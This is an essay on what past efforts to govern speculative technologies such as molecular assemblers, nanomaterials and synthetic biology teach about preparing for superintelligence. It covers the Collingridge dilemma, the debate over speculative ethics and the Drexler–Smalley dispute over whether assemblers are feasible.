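# What past efforts to govern speculative technologies teach about preparing for superintelligence

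## What speculative technologies are and how people have tried to govern them

A speculative technology is one whose key capability nobody has demonstrated, though people already argue about its effects. The usual example is the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine smaller than a living cell that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules one at a time. Engineers, philosophers and legislators have argued about its dangers since the 1980s.

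Calling a technology speculative describes the evidence for it at a given date and leaves open whether it can exist. The American engineer Eric Drexler recalled in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that some geneticists had called genetic engineering impossible in 1959, though it had become an industry by the time he wrote.

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research, belongs to the same class. Such a system, unlike a program that can only play chess, could run any research laboratory better than its current staff and design its own successor. The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) lists "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the societal concerns that federal researchers must consider.

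### Assessment, anticipation and the Collingridge dilemma

The most familiar tool for governing a new technology is technology assessment, the organised study of its likely consequences to inform decisions about it. In the 2003 act, for example, Congress told the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to find out whether manufacturing by molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. The council gave its answer in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the whole federal nanotechnology programme.

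Formal technology assessments have rarely given societies the advance guidance they promised, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that looks back over forty years of environmental and safety regulation. They shifted to easier questions or became mere paperwork. Part of the problem is that an innovation's benefits are easier to see early on than its harms. The benefits tend to be concrete, quick and private, while the harms tend to be diffuse, late and shared.

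Anticipatory governance is a newer approach that does not rely on prediction. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines foresight (writing several plausible futures for people to argue over), public engagement, and work by social scientists inside laboratories. In one case, Guston's centre at Arizona State University held a scenario workshop with a laboratory that was designing a table-top device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. The researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards. This is a modest result, reported by the centre's own director, but it is the kind of change the approach is meant to produce. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) concedes that the approach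 may not be a complete solution.

Both tools run into the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". The car is the standard example. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and by then whole industries had an interest in resisting change.

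Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma constantly and neglect the remedies. He advised societies to keep several technical options open rather than depend on one, and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct. It is easier to change course with a system of many small units than with a few enormous plants and their specialised infrastructure.

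Experience since 1980 has also made the dilemma less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new products often cause harm in familiar ways. A novel engine still emits combustion gases, which chemists already understand, so regulators need not wait for the damage to learn its mechanism. Regulators usually lag and then catch up, but according to the article, this works only if nature undergoes no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime, a condition that matters a great deal here.

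Neither consideration helps much with speculative technologies, because the feared harm often works through a mechanism nobody has observed, and it may be permanent. The early half of the dilemma is also harsher, because regulators have no working version of the technology to examine, unlike the first regulators of cars.

### Assemblers, nanomaterials and synthetic biology

Drexler began his 1986 proposal with the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins by following instructions in RNA. He reasoned that if natural molecular machines can follow instructions, engineers can design new ones. Biochemists would first learn to make proteins that fold predictably, which would then be used as tools to build tougher machines from other materials. These machines, which he called assemblers, would hold a workpiece and bond molecules to it one by one at chosen spots, which chemists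 can seldom do by mixing reagents. He thought assemblers could make almost anything that natural law permits, including more assemblers, and expected them to arrive within "ten to fifty years".

The copying made the proposal alarming. If replicating machines escaped and fed on living matter, they might consume the biosphere, the scenario that people came to call grey goo. Drexler's book already contained a plan for governing the danger:

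- Whoever developed assemblers first would keep replicators behind multiple walls or in space laboratories, and would build them to stop after a fixed number of copies or to need synthetic "vitamins" found only in the laboratory.
- The public would receive limited assemblers, able to make only what their designers had programmed, and thumb-sized sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in.
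- Secrecy about the first methods would buy some time. In the long run the world would need "active shields", nanomachines that fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight bacteria.

Drexler saw a gap in this plan. Engineers would probably need assemblers to build the shields, so a period of danger would come first.

Drexler used "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" interchangeably, for building with control over individual molecules. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the government programme that made the word famous, defined it by size, as work with matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. President Clinton announced the programme in January 2000 (Roco 2023, *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years*). Its definition includes nanomaterials, which are manufactured particles, tubes and coatings, many of them already in products. Eleven agencies reported about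 $1.1 billion of nanotechnology research in fiscal 2005, by the National Research Council's count. Very little of the money went toward assemblers. According to *An overview of nanotechnology*, published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, the large majority of it went to work other than atomically precise manufacturing, the later name for making products with every atom in a specified place.

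"Nanotechnology" now covered both a machine that did not exist and an ingredient of sunscreen, so a critic could ask about grey goo and an official could reply with toxicity data. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream?*, reviewed nearly ninety papers on governing the field and found it unclear what was being governed. Regulators could focus on what a substance is made of, how it behaves when it is very small, or what people use it for. He suspected that use would matter most in the end, in which case "nano" would be a poor category for regulation.

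Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, genomes and cells by engineering methods. Genetic engineers in the 1970s moved existing genes between organisms, while synthetic biologists can also design a sequence on a computer and have a machine make the DNA. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a self-replicating bacterial cell with a completely synthetic genome, and President Obama asked his bioethics commission for a report, as its chair Gutmann (2011) explains in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology*. The field is only partly speculative, since Venter's cell existed but several of the abilities people feared did not. Much of the work is also dual use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. For example, methods that help make a vaccine may also help make a pathogen.

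### The main episodes, 1975 to 2024

- February 1975: biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety conditions for experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms.
- 1986: Drexler published *Engines of Creation*.
- January 2000: Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Its cumulative funding from 2001 to 2023 came to about $40 billion, according to the National Science Foundation's *NNI at 20 years*.
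- 3 December 2003: the nanotechnology act became law. Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, required research on societal concerns and regular public input, and ordered a study of whether responsible development needed standards or guidelines, with self-replicating machines and the development of AI among its topics.
- 29 July 2004: Britain's national academies of science and engineering published the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004). Its urgent call was for research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles.
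- 16 December 2010: the US bioethics commission released its report on synthetic biology, *New Directions* (2010). The commission cited uncertainty about the risks and asked for better federal coordination, continuing risk analysis and more ethics education for researchers, according to its press release, *Presidential Commission on Bioethics Calls for Enhanced Federal Oversight* (2010).
- December 2024: thirty-eight scientists, Venter among them, warned against mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. The warning was Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), *Confronting risks of mirror life*. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, as Scientific American reported in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

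### Scoring an effort when the feared event never comes

No epidemic of recombinant organisms followed Asilomar, no replicator has escaped, and nobody has made a mirror bacterium. This record is weak evidence either that the worriers were foolish or that they saved everyone. The harm may have been impossible from the start, or someone may have prevented it. It may still happen, since Drexler's fifty years run to 2036. The danger may also have been real and the precautions useless, in which case the world was lucky.

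Years without a disaster are weak evidence of whether it was impossible, prevented or avoided by luck. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer gives equal odds to three hypotheses about a feared disaster: it is impossible; it is possible, and precautions hold the risk to 0.1 percent a year; or it is possible, the precautions do nothing, and the risk is 1 percent a year. The chance of forty years without a disaster is 100 percent on the first hypothesis, about 96 percent on the second and about 67 percent on the third. By Bayes' rule, after forty such years the observer should assign the hypotheses probabilities of roughly 38, 37 and 25 percent. This slightly weakens the case for luck and does almost nothing to separate "impossible" from "prevented". The record is even less informative when a technology is delayed, because a technology that does not exist yet cannot cause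 a disaster, however dangerous it would be.

It helps, then, to stop asking whether an effort "worked" and to put three narrower questions to it.

A fair test of whether people judged a risk correctly compares their judgement with the evidence available at the time, using later evidence as a check. If a disaster does not occur within a decade, that refutes someone who called it certain in that period, but not someone who gave it a one-in-twenty chance. People can pass this test even if nobody listens to them.

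Cancelled experiments, redirected funding and new agency rules are often good evidence that behaviour changed. It is harder to show that a governance effort caused the change, since a laboratory may drop a project because it was failing anyway. People have occasionally reviewed past efforts. Five years after the British report of 2004, the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) collected reflections on it from scientists and others who had followed the subject. Such retrospectives are a reasonable place to start, though participants' memories are weaker evidence than budgets and laboratory records.

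The hard question is whether the change mattered, because answering it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. When a harm is continuing, analysts can count it before and after the change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, and credits tighter controls for the decline.

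Rare catastrophes offer no such baseline, but prevention can still leave evidence. The article's main example is civilian nuclear power. In the 1970s many people expected it to cause a catastrophe, and Collingridge considered it the clearest example of his dilemma. The United States has since had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero. The article attributes this record to precautions built into the system: redundant safety equipment and procedures, trained staff, and a fairly small number of competent operators.

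That credit is plausible for two reasons. First, plants have had many operational failures that released little or no radiation. Second, there is a contrast with Chernobyl, where untrained operators recklessly ran a dangerously designed reactor in 1986. About thirty-five people died soon afterwards, and later cancers are projected to kill about 4,000. One comparison across two very different countries does not settle the matter, but it is far better evidence than an absence of accidents alone.

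An assembler has no operating history, no recorded near-misses and no badly run counterpart abroad. For such a technology, documents are often enough to apply the first two tests, but the third requires showing that somebody was on course to build it, that they stopped because of the warning, and that nobody else would soon have taken their place.

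## Deciding whether a hypothetical danger deserves attention

People can think of far more hypothetical dangers than they have time to study, so somebody has to decide which ones deserve attention before anyone assesses the technologies or writes rules for them. Between 2007 and 2010, philosophers of nanotechnology argued at length about how to make that choice, after one of them attacked much of his colleagues' work.

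### The case against speculative ethics

When Alfred Nordmann published *If and Then* (2007), many ethicists were debating technologies that would make people immortal or let machines read their thoughts. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called this speculative ethics, his critical name for debate that treats a merely possible future as if it were on its way. His argument has four premises.

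In "If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics", Alfred Nordmann describes "if-and-then" statements, which open with a possible development and close with a consequence that seems to demand action now. Along the way, the writer stops treating the development as hypothetical. One of his examples came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology: if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, then societies must prepare for global abundance and reorganise their economies. This preparation is urgent only if molecular manufacturing is coming, but the statement introduces it only as a possibility.

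Nordmann's example about life extension takes the same step and adds an accusation. He grants that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed soon is already complicit in murder. He quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. That remark is much milder than the accusation, so the example is a little unfair to de Grey.

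Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is "scarce" and that debates about remote futures use it up while present technology goes unexamined. His main example is deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors use implanted electrodes to relieve tremors or severe depression. Switching on the electrodes can immediately return a patient to a nearly normal life, but it also changes moods and raises the prospect of controlling people remotely. He thought this deserved the attention that ethicists were giving to imaginary mind-reading machines.

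His last premise is that some questions about transformed humans are unintelligible. He asks whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and answers that nobody is in a position to judge. He says debaters avoid this difficulty by treating a person as a machine with separate settings, such as strength or intelligence, and asking whether each could be raised.

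Nordmann thought some future dangers deserved attention. He approved of how people had handled global warming. They first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it, without calling for an ethics of life in a world under water. According to *Against nanoethics*, a physicist's post on the blog Soft Machines about a meeting near Edinburgh, he also recommended that historians and statisticians examine the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claims about exponential progress, and that a scientific academy report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility.

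### From too little ethics to too much

In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto complained that nanotechnology was advancing rapidly while work on its ethics lagged behind. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, found that nanotechnology ethics had since acquired its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. By then the ethics had moved ahead of the science, which created a new gap between them.

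Their explanation was partly economic. Funders wanted ethics research to build trust and anticipate objections, and ethicists responded with too much speculation. The most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to ask for it, because a philosopher who debates the dangers of a machine lends credibility to the idea that the machine will work.

Nordmann and Rip also gave scientific reasons for doubting the scenarios ethicists favoured. Nobody could predict how a thought-reading implant would perform, because the brain adapts to an implant, with some parts taking over the work of others. Yet ethicists were already discussing privacy in a world where machines routinely read thoughts. That scenario also depended on linguistics and cognitive psychology advancing as fast as sensors. In nanomedicine, ethicists worried that doctors would diagnose more diseases than they could treat. Nordmann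 and Rip replied that more data do not improve diagnosis until researchers establish how the data relate to the disease.

They proposed that ethicists discuss the "quality of promises" before their consequences. This is good advice for threats too.

### Two replies

The philosopher Rebecca Roache had answered Nordmann in 2008. She called speculation a red herring and argued that ethicists should put their effort where it protects or produces the most value, which depends on the stakes as well as the odds. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a severe enough outcome is worth preparing for even when it is highly unlikely. A rule against speculative scenarios would therefore exclude some of the most important ethical work and leave scientists without guidance on where their research might lead.

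Huw Price (2024) has since turned the same idea into a slogan in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the Space Shuttle Challenger. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died.

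Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, took a middle position in 2010. He agreed with the critics that speculative work is never applied ethics, because judgements about what to do depend on knowledge of consequences, and proposed calling it "explorative philosophy". He considered it legitimate, provided that its practitioners first make clear how much anyone knows about the future they are discussing.

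Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, lists three reasons Grunwald gave for examining visions: they have real consequences, people should prepare for worst cases, and examining them teaches people about themselves. The first reason is the hardest for Nordmann to answer. Congress ordered a study of molecular self-assembly in 2003 because legislators had already encountered such a vision and needed advice on whether to believe it.

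### How the premises hold up

Nordmann is right about the logic of "if and then". Suppose assemblers have a 5 percent chance of being built and, if built, a 50 percent chance of bringing global abundance. The chance of abundance by that route is 2.5 percent, and a writer who continues to treat it as 2.5 percent makes no mistake. But the logic doesn't show that 2.5 percent is too low to think about.

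Nordmann overreached in applying the point to AI. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it was at least as unwarranted to assume human-level AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. He concluded that people should consider that it might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann thought Bostrom was inferring equal odds from uncertainty, and compared this to creationists' arguments. But Bostrom's conclusion required only that the odds be too large to ignore. Ignorance alone cannot show that the odds are that large, and Bostrom's passage offered little else. Still, by 2023 the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing whether AI might threaten humanity's existence, as Price notes, so AI was a poor choice for a list of subjects too remote to discuss.

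Much of the disagreement is about who must prove what. Nordmann puts the burden on whoever raises the alarm, as with climate change. Price puts the heavier burden on whoever dismisses it, because wrongly dismissing a danger does more harm than wrongly heeding one. His rule has a known weakness called Pascal's mugging, in which a person can win any argument by claiming a big enough disaster, however improbable. Price answers that anyone using the rule must rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, which concedes something to Nordmann. It is reasonable to expect those who raise an alarm to first give a credible account of how the danger could arise, and their opponents to then explain why they are confident it will not.

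The premise that concern is scarce holds for one person's working week, but much less for a whole society. Nanoethics grew from almost nothing to more than 100 publications in a few years because someone funded it. And a philosopher who stops studying mind-reading machines may turn to free will and never study deep-brain stimulation, which is already in use.

Researchers can test whether discussing hypothetical dangers distracts people from present ones, and the best test so far concerns AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential items made people rate AI as more capable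 of causing a catastrophe, but did not reliably reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where readers of the existential items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A third experiment with 4,800 people found no such drop. These experiments are good evidence about public opinion, but they are weak evidence about the researchers, funders and legislators whose time Nordmann was worried about.

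Evidence that academic debate about human enhancement draws on current science is mixed. In *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, Żuradzki, Bystranowski and Dranseika (2025) used software to sort 19,488 texts from seven leading bioethics journals by topic, then selected 1,360 on enhancement and related subjects and traced nearly 11,000 of their references. About half led to journals in natural science and engineering, but they found no strong evidence that recent discoveries in biology had influenced the debate, which they attributed to "science-fictional habits of mind". Nordmann's complaint about the quality of the work therefore looks justified.

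His complaint that it draws attention away from other topics looks weaker. By the same count, enhancement rose from 0.03 percent of the material in the late 1970s to only 0.97 percent in 2016–20, so it cannot have displaced much else in bioethics. The problem may have been worse in nanoethics. Nordmann and Rip said that most of that field was too futuristic, but they supported this with examples rather than a count. Ferrari, by contrast, found that the debate centred on the risks of nanoparticles, and objected that many authors treated risk as the only issue.

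Remote possibilities can also become urgent. Ethicists discussed the genetic enhancement of humans for years before anyone could attempt it, and in 2018 an experimenter in China produced the first gene-edited babies. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, an essay in The New Atlantis, contrasts nanoethics with bioethics, which began with medical practices that already existed. That was a sound way to start, but bioethics also had to consider practices that did not yet exist.

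The premise about unintelligible questions applies to some questions about human enhancement but not to questions about catastrophe. It may well be impossible to say whether a radically altered person would be better off, since the standards might change along with the person. But most of the dangers in this field do not require that judgement. Everyone understands, for example, what it would mean for an engineered organism to kill people.

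### Dividing a budget of attention

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. A foundation can pay for ten researcher-years of work on two dangers. The first has a 90 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, and the second has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100 million. The expected deaths are 900 and 100,000, which seems to favour spending everything on the second danger.

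But expected deaths measure the size of a problem, and the foundation also needs to know how much of it research can remove. Suppose the first year of research would cut the likely harm by 10 percent but the vast harm by only 0.1 percent, because nobody has a prototype to study. That year would save 90 expected lives if spent on the likely danger and 100 if spent on the vast one.

Say also that returns diminish, so that the benefit grows with the square root of the time spent and four years achieve twice as much as one. If the foundation spends *x* years on the likely danger, the expected number of lives saved is

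90√*x* + 100√(10 − *x*)

The expected number of lives saved is largest when *x*/(10 − *x*) = (90/100)² = 0.81, or about 4.5 years on the likely danger and 5.5 on the vast one. This split saves about 425 lives, compared with 285 if all ten years go to the likely danger and 316 if they all go to the vast one.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years on the likely danger | Years on the vast danger |
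|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Vast danger has a 1-in-100 chance | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Vast danger has a 1-in-10,000 chance | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| A year of early work cuts the vast harm by only 0.01 percent | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Later work could do 80 percent as much about the vast harm | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Later work could do just as much | 10 | 0 |

The last two rows concern waiting. If researchers could do most of the work later, starting now gains only the part they could not make up. In the starting case, a first year of work on the vast danger saves 100 lives in expectation. If later work could save 80 of those, starting early adds 20. The table leaves out another advantage of waiting, which is that people may have learned by then that the danger is imaginary and can spend nothing on it. But according to the Collingridge dilemma, a technology may be much harder to change by the time its dangers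 are clear.

A tenfold change in probability, up or down, is enough to commit almost the whole budget to one danger. Well-informed people can easily disagree by more than that about a machine nobody has built, so Roache's principle cannot by itself determine how to divide the budget. It does explain why a low probability is no reason to stop considering a danger. It is often sensible to first fund a study to narrow the range of probability estimates, which is close to what Nordmann wanted from his academy report.

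The arithmetic also shows how Pascal's mugging works. The probability of a disaster is multiplied by its death toll, so an advocate who imagines ten times as many victims can win the funding without offering any new evidence.

### Legal responsibility for machines

Nordmann's 2007 list of if-and-then arguments included the claim that if machines acquire ever more agency, then legislators must change criminal codes to hold the machines responsible. He attributed the idea to the futurologist Ian Pearson, among many others. State legislatures in the United States are now considering the wider question of whether the law should ever treat an AI system as a person, and so far they have decided against it.

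In July 2022, Idaho passed the first state law denying legal personhood to AI, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article. The law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota and Utah followed, then Tennessee, bringing the total to four states, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2.

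Missouri's *HB 1769*, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. According to AI Frontiers, an AI system could not bear responsibility for a harm under recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin. This is the reverse of what Pearson proposed, since it leaves people and companies responsible for what their machines do.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls such laws premature and too categorical. It points out that Anthropic, an AI company, describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain".

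This history fully supports neither side of the older debate. Nordmann was right that 2007 was too early to rewrite criminal codes. But fifteen years later legislators passed a law on a related question, and they had to vote whether or not philosophers had studied it first. Thinking about machine responsibility in 2007 would have taken a few people some time, whereas a law is a much larger commitment and should require much stronger evidence.

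### Questions for screening a hypothetical danger

Often nobody can supply even rough probabilities. Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, offers a way to proceed without them. He studies "mere possibility arguments", which draw a conclusion about whether to take an action solely from the premise that it can lead to some outcome. Such an argument is sometimes good enough. If a visitor to an arms factory points a new pistol at his own head for fun, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even if nobody has any grounds for thinking it is, because he loses nothing by putting it down.

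Anyone can produce such arguments without limit, because almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The first is whether an opposite effect is at least as plausible. Flying robots the size of insects might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The second is whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. Critics feared a "nano divide" between those who have nanotechnology and those who lack it, but any useful invention can create such a divide, so the fear is no argument against nanotechnology in particular.

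*Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) added a scientific check of each argument. It also added three signs that an argument should be taken seriously: novelty, effects without limit in space or time, and interference with complex systems.

These tests, together with the parts of the nanoethics debate that hold up, suggest six questions to ask before taking up a hypothetical danger:

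1. Has anyone described a mechanism that specialists can check? It should rely on things people could plausibly build, which is a much smaller set than everything the laws of physics allow.
2. Is the danger specific to this technology, and more plausible than an opposite benefit?
3. Would the harm be permanent, or spread without limit? If so, even a low probability justifies some study.
4. What can people do now that they could not do as well later? Some early work needs no forecast of particular devices. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, notes that people knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, however engineers developed it.
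5. What would the same people and money do otherwise? A critic who complains of distraction should be able to name the neglected project.
6. How much would the proposed response cost if the danger proved imaginary? A feasibility study can go ahead on thin evidence, while a ban on research needs a good deal more.

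## Judging whether a feared technology is possible: the molecular assembler

Drexler described his assembler in enough detail for chemists and physicists to check the idea, and forty years later they still disagree about whether it would work. His theory breaks no known law of physics, but nobody can yet build the machines it describes. Some reviewers handled this difficulty much better than others.

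### How an assembler would work

Instead of relying on random collisions in a liquid, an assembler would carry each reactive molecule to its place and push, a technique called mechanosynthesis. It would repeat five steps:

1. A molecular tool, which is a rigid molecule that serves as a handle, picks up a small reactive fragment such as a pair of carbon atoms.
2. A computer-controlled arm moves the tool until the fragment is within about 0.1 nanometres of its target, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.
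3. The arm presses the fragment against the workpiece, and a new bond forms.
4. The arm pulls back. If the new bond holds better than the fragment's bond to the tool, the fragment stays behind.
5. The machine reloads the tool and moves to the next position.

Engineers would have to choose reactions in which the fourth step goes the right way. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) shows one that Drexler conceived for carbon. The arm pushes a carbon fragment into place, twists it 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds to the tool, then pulls to break the other.

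One arm working alone would be far too slow to build a one-kilogram object. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, Drexler proposed devices that each perform more than a million operations a second and together assemble an object of that mass in under 10,000 seconds, or about three hours. These figures come from a summary by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. An arm that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to position them all, and finishing in three hours would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ such arms.

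Nobody could make that many arms one by one, so the machines would have to make each other. A machine that can build almost anything can also build its own parts, as long as they are made of materials it can handle. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls this property closure and notes that a semiconductor plant lacks it because it cannot make another semiconductor plant. Starting from one arm, the machines would reach the required number after about 52 doublings. Drexler's targets also included a doubling time of under 10,000 seconds, which would complete the process in about six days.

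### From copying to grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion replicators. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, but the chemicals would run out long before then.

A replicator becomes grey goo only if it can escape its container and feed itself. It would have to carry its own instructions, find energy, break living matter down into usable molecules, and keep working in water and dirt. Bacteria do all of this, so it is physically possible. But a machine that copies itself from purified chemicals in a sealed chamber needs none of these abilities, and its designers would have no commercial reason to add them.

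Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made this argument in a 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Institute of Physics announced in a press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). Their proposed factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and could build nothing without a supply of purified raw materials. It could still make another factory when its owner wanted one. The machines engineers built while developing it would be tools that could not operate by themselves. Drexler and Phoenix accepted that runaway replicators were possible in theory, but thought someone would have to engineer them deliberately and with great difficulty.

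This is a good argument that grey goo won't be made by accident, but a weaker one that it won't be made deliberately, because a terrorist would not necessarily want the design that is simplest for a manufacturer. Phoenix himself thought it likely that someone would eventually try to make grey goo, according to Open Philanthropy, but he and Drexler expected other dangers to arrive first. Factories that can copy themselves could quickly and cheaply produce new weapons that don't need to replicate, including drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Drexler, who had done more than anyone to start the fear of grey goo, complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that it had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition.

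### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

All of this assumes that the chemistry works. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that it doesn't.

Smalley wrote, in a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers." Several atoms move at once in a chemical reaction, and he argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

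Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange that followed. He said he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need no fingers because they stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley then argued instead that assemblers could do precise chemistry if they worked like enzymes, but that enzymes need water, and nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, steel, or copper. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would hold molecules in position mechanically. By his calculations, carefully chosen reactions could run a million times a second as reliably as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would choose different conditions or a different target.

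In his last letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He agreed that the molecules would react, but said that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want." He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

The Foresight Institute took the exchange as a concession by Smalley, since he now agreed that assemblers could use something like enzymes. That reading is generous to Drexler, the institute's co-founder, because Smalley accepted the point only to argue that such assemblers could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", as Baum records.

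Neither man proved his case. Smalley refuted a design Drexler had not proposed, and treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an admission that none existed. This doesn't follow, because people often know that something is possible before they know how to do it. But Drexler could not point to a working example of the reactions he needed. When Smalley asked about chemistry, much of Drexler's reply was about conveyors, computers and backup parts, which matter only if the chemistry works.

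Richard Jones, a British physicist, raised a different problem in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. Molecules constantly bombard very small machines, making their parts shake and flex, and surfaces that would slide past each other in a car engine tend to stick at that scale. Drexler had cited the molecular machines in cells as evidence. Jones replied that these are soft and flexible and that evolution has adapted them to exploit the shaking, so they prove that molecular machines can work but not that rigid ones can.

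Jones thought Drexler's approach was the least likely route to deliver results, but he did not think it contradicted any physical law. His verdict is more careful than Smalley's. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he added that the shaking would be most serious for machines in ordinary conditions rather than in a very cold vacuum. He also found a huge gap in the plan for developing the technology. Drexler favoured starting with soft, biological machines, while his allies Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to build with diamond-like materials from the start.

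### Two official answers

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering discussed assemblers briefly in their 2004 report, mainly in Annex D. They had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed literature, and found no interest among mainstream scientists or industry in developing them. They did not expect such machines in the foreseeable future. They also cited Drexler's own view that grey goo was the wrong thing to focus on.

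That conclusion had little support. Open Philanthropy found that the relevant pages cited only the Drexler–Smalley letters, the paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist. The pages also seemed to be more about the free-moving assemblers Drexler described in 1986 than the factories he proposed later.

A lack of interest is good evidence that nobody will build an assembler soon, but weak evidence about whether anyone can. In 2003, a year before the report came out, Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used a microscope tip to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put it back by mechanical force. diyhpl.us' *molecular manufacturing*, an online technical overview, calls this the first demonstration of mechanosynthesis on silicon. The experiment was very far from an assembler, but a feasibility study should discuss this kind of evidence.

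The American review of 2006 went further. Congress had asked only about self-assembly, in which molecules settle into a pattern without guidance, as water does when it freezes. The National Research Council's chapter answering Congress, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), reports that manufacturers already make membranes and simple medical sensors this way. An assembler instead guides every step, so the committee chose to consider also the broader question of whether anyone could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision.

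The committee found this hard to judge because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, and it named no specific error in his calculations. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, and to studies of space elevators, which would need cables made of a material not yet available. The comparison is fair to both supporters and skeptics, since rockets reached space within a few decades but nobody has built a space elevator.

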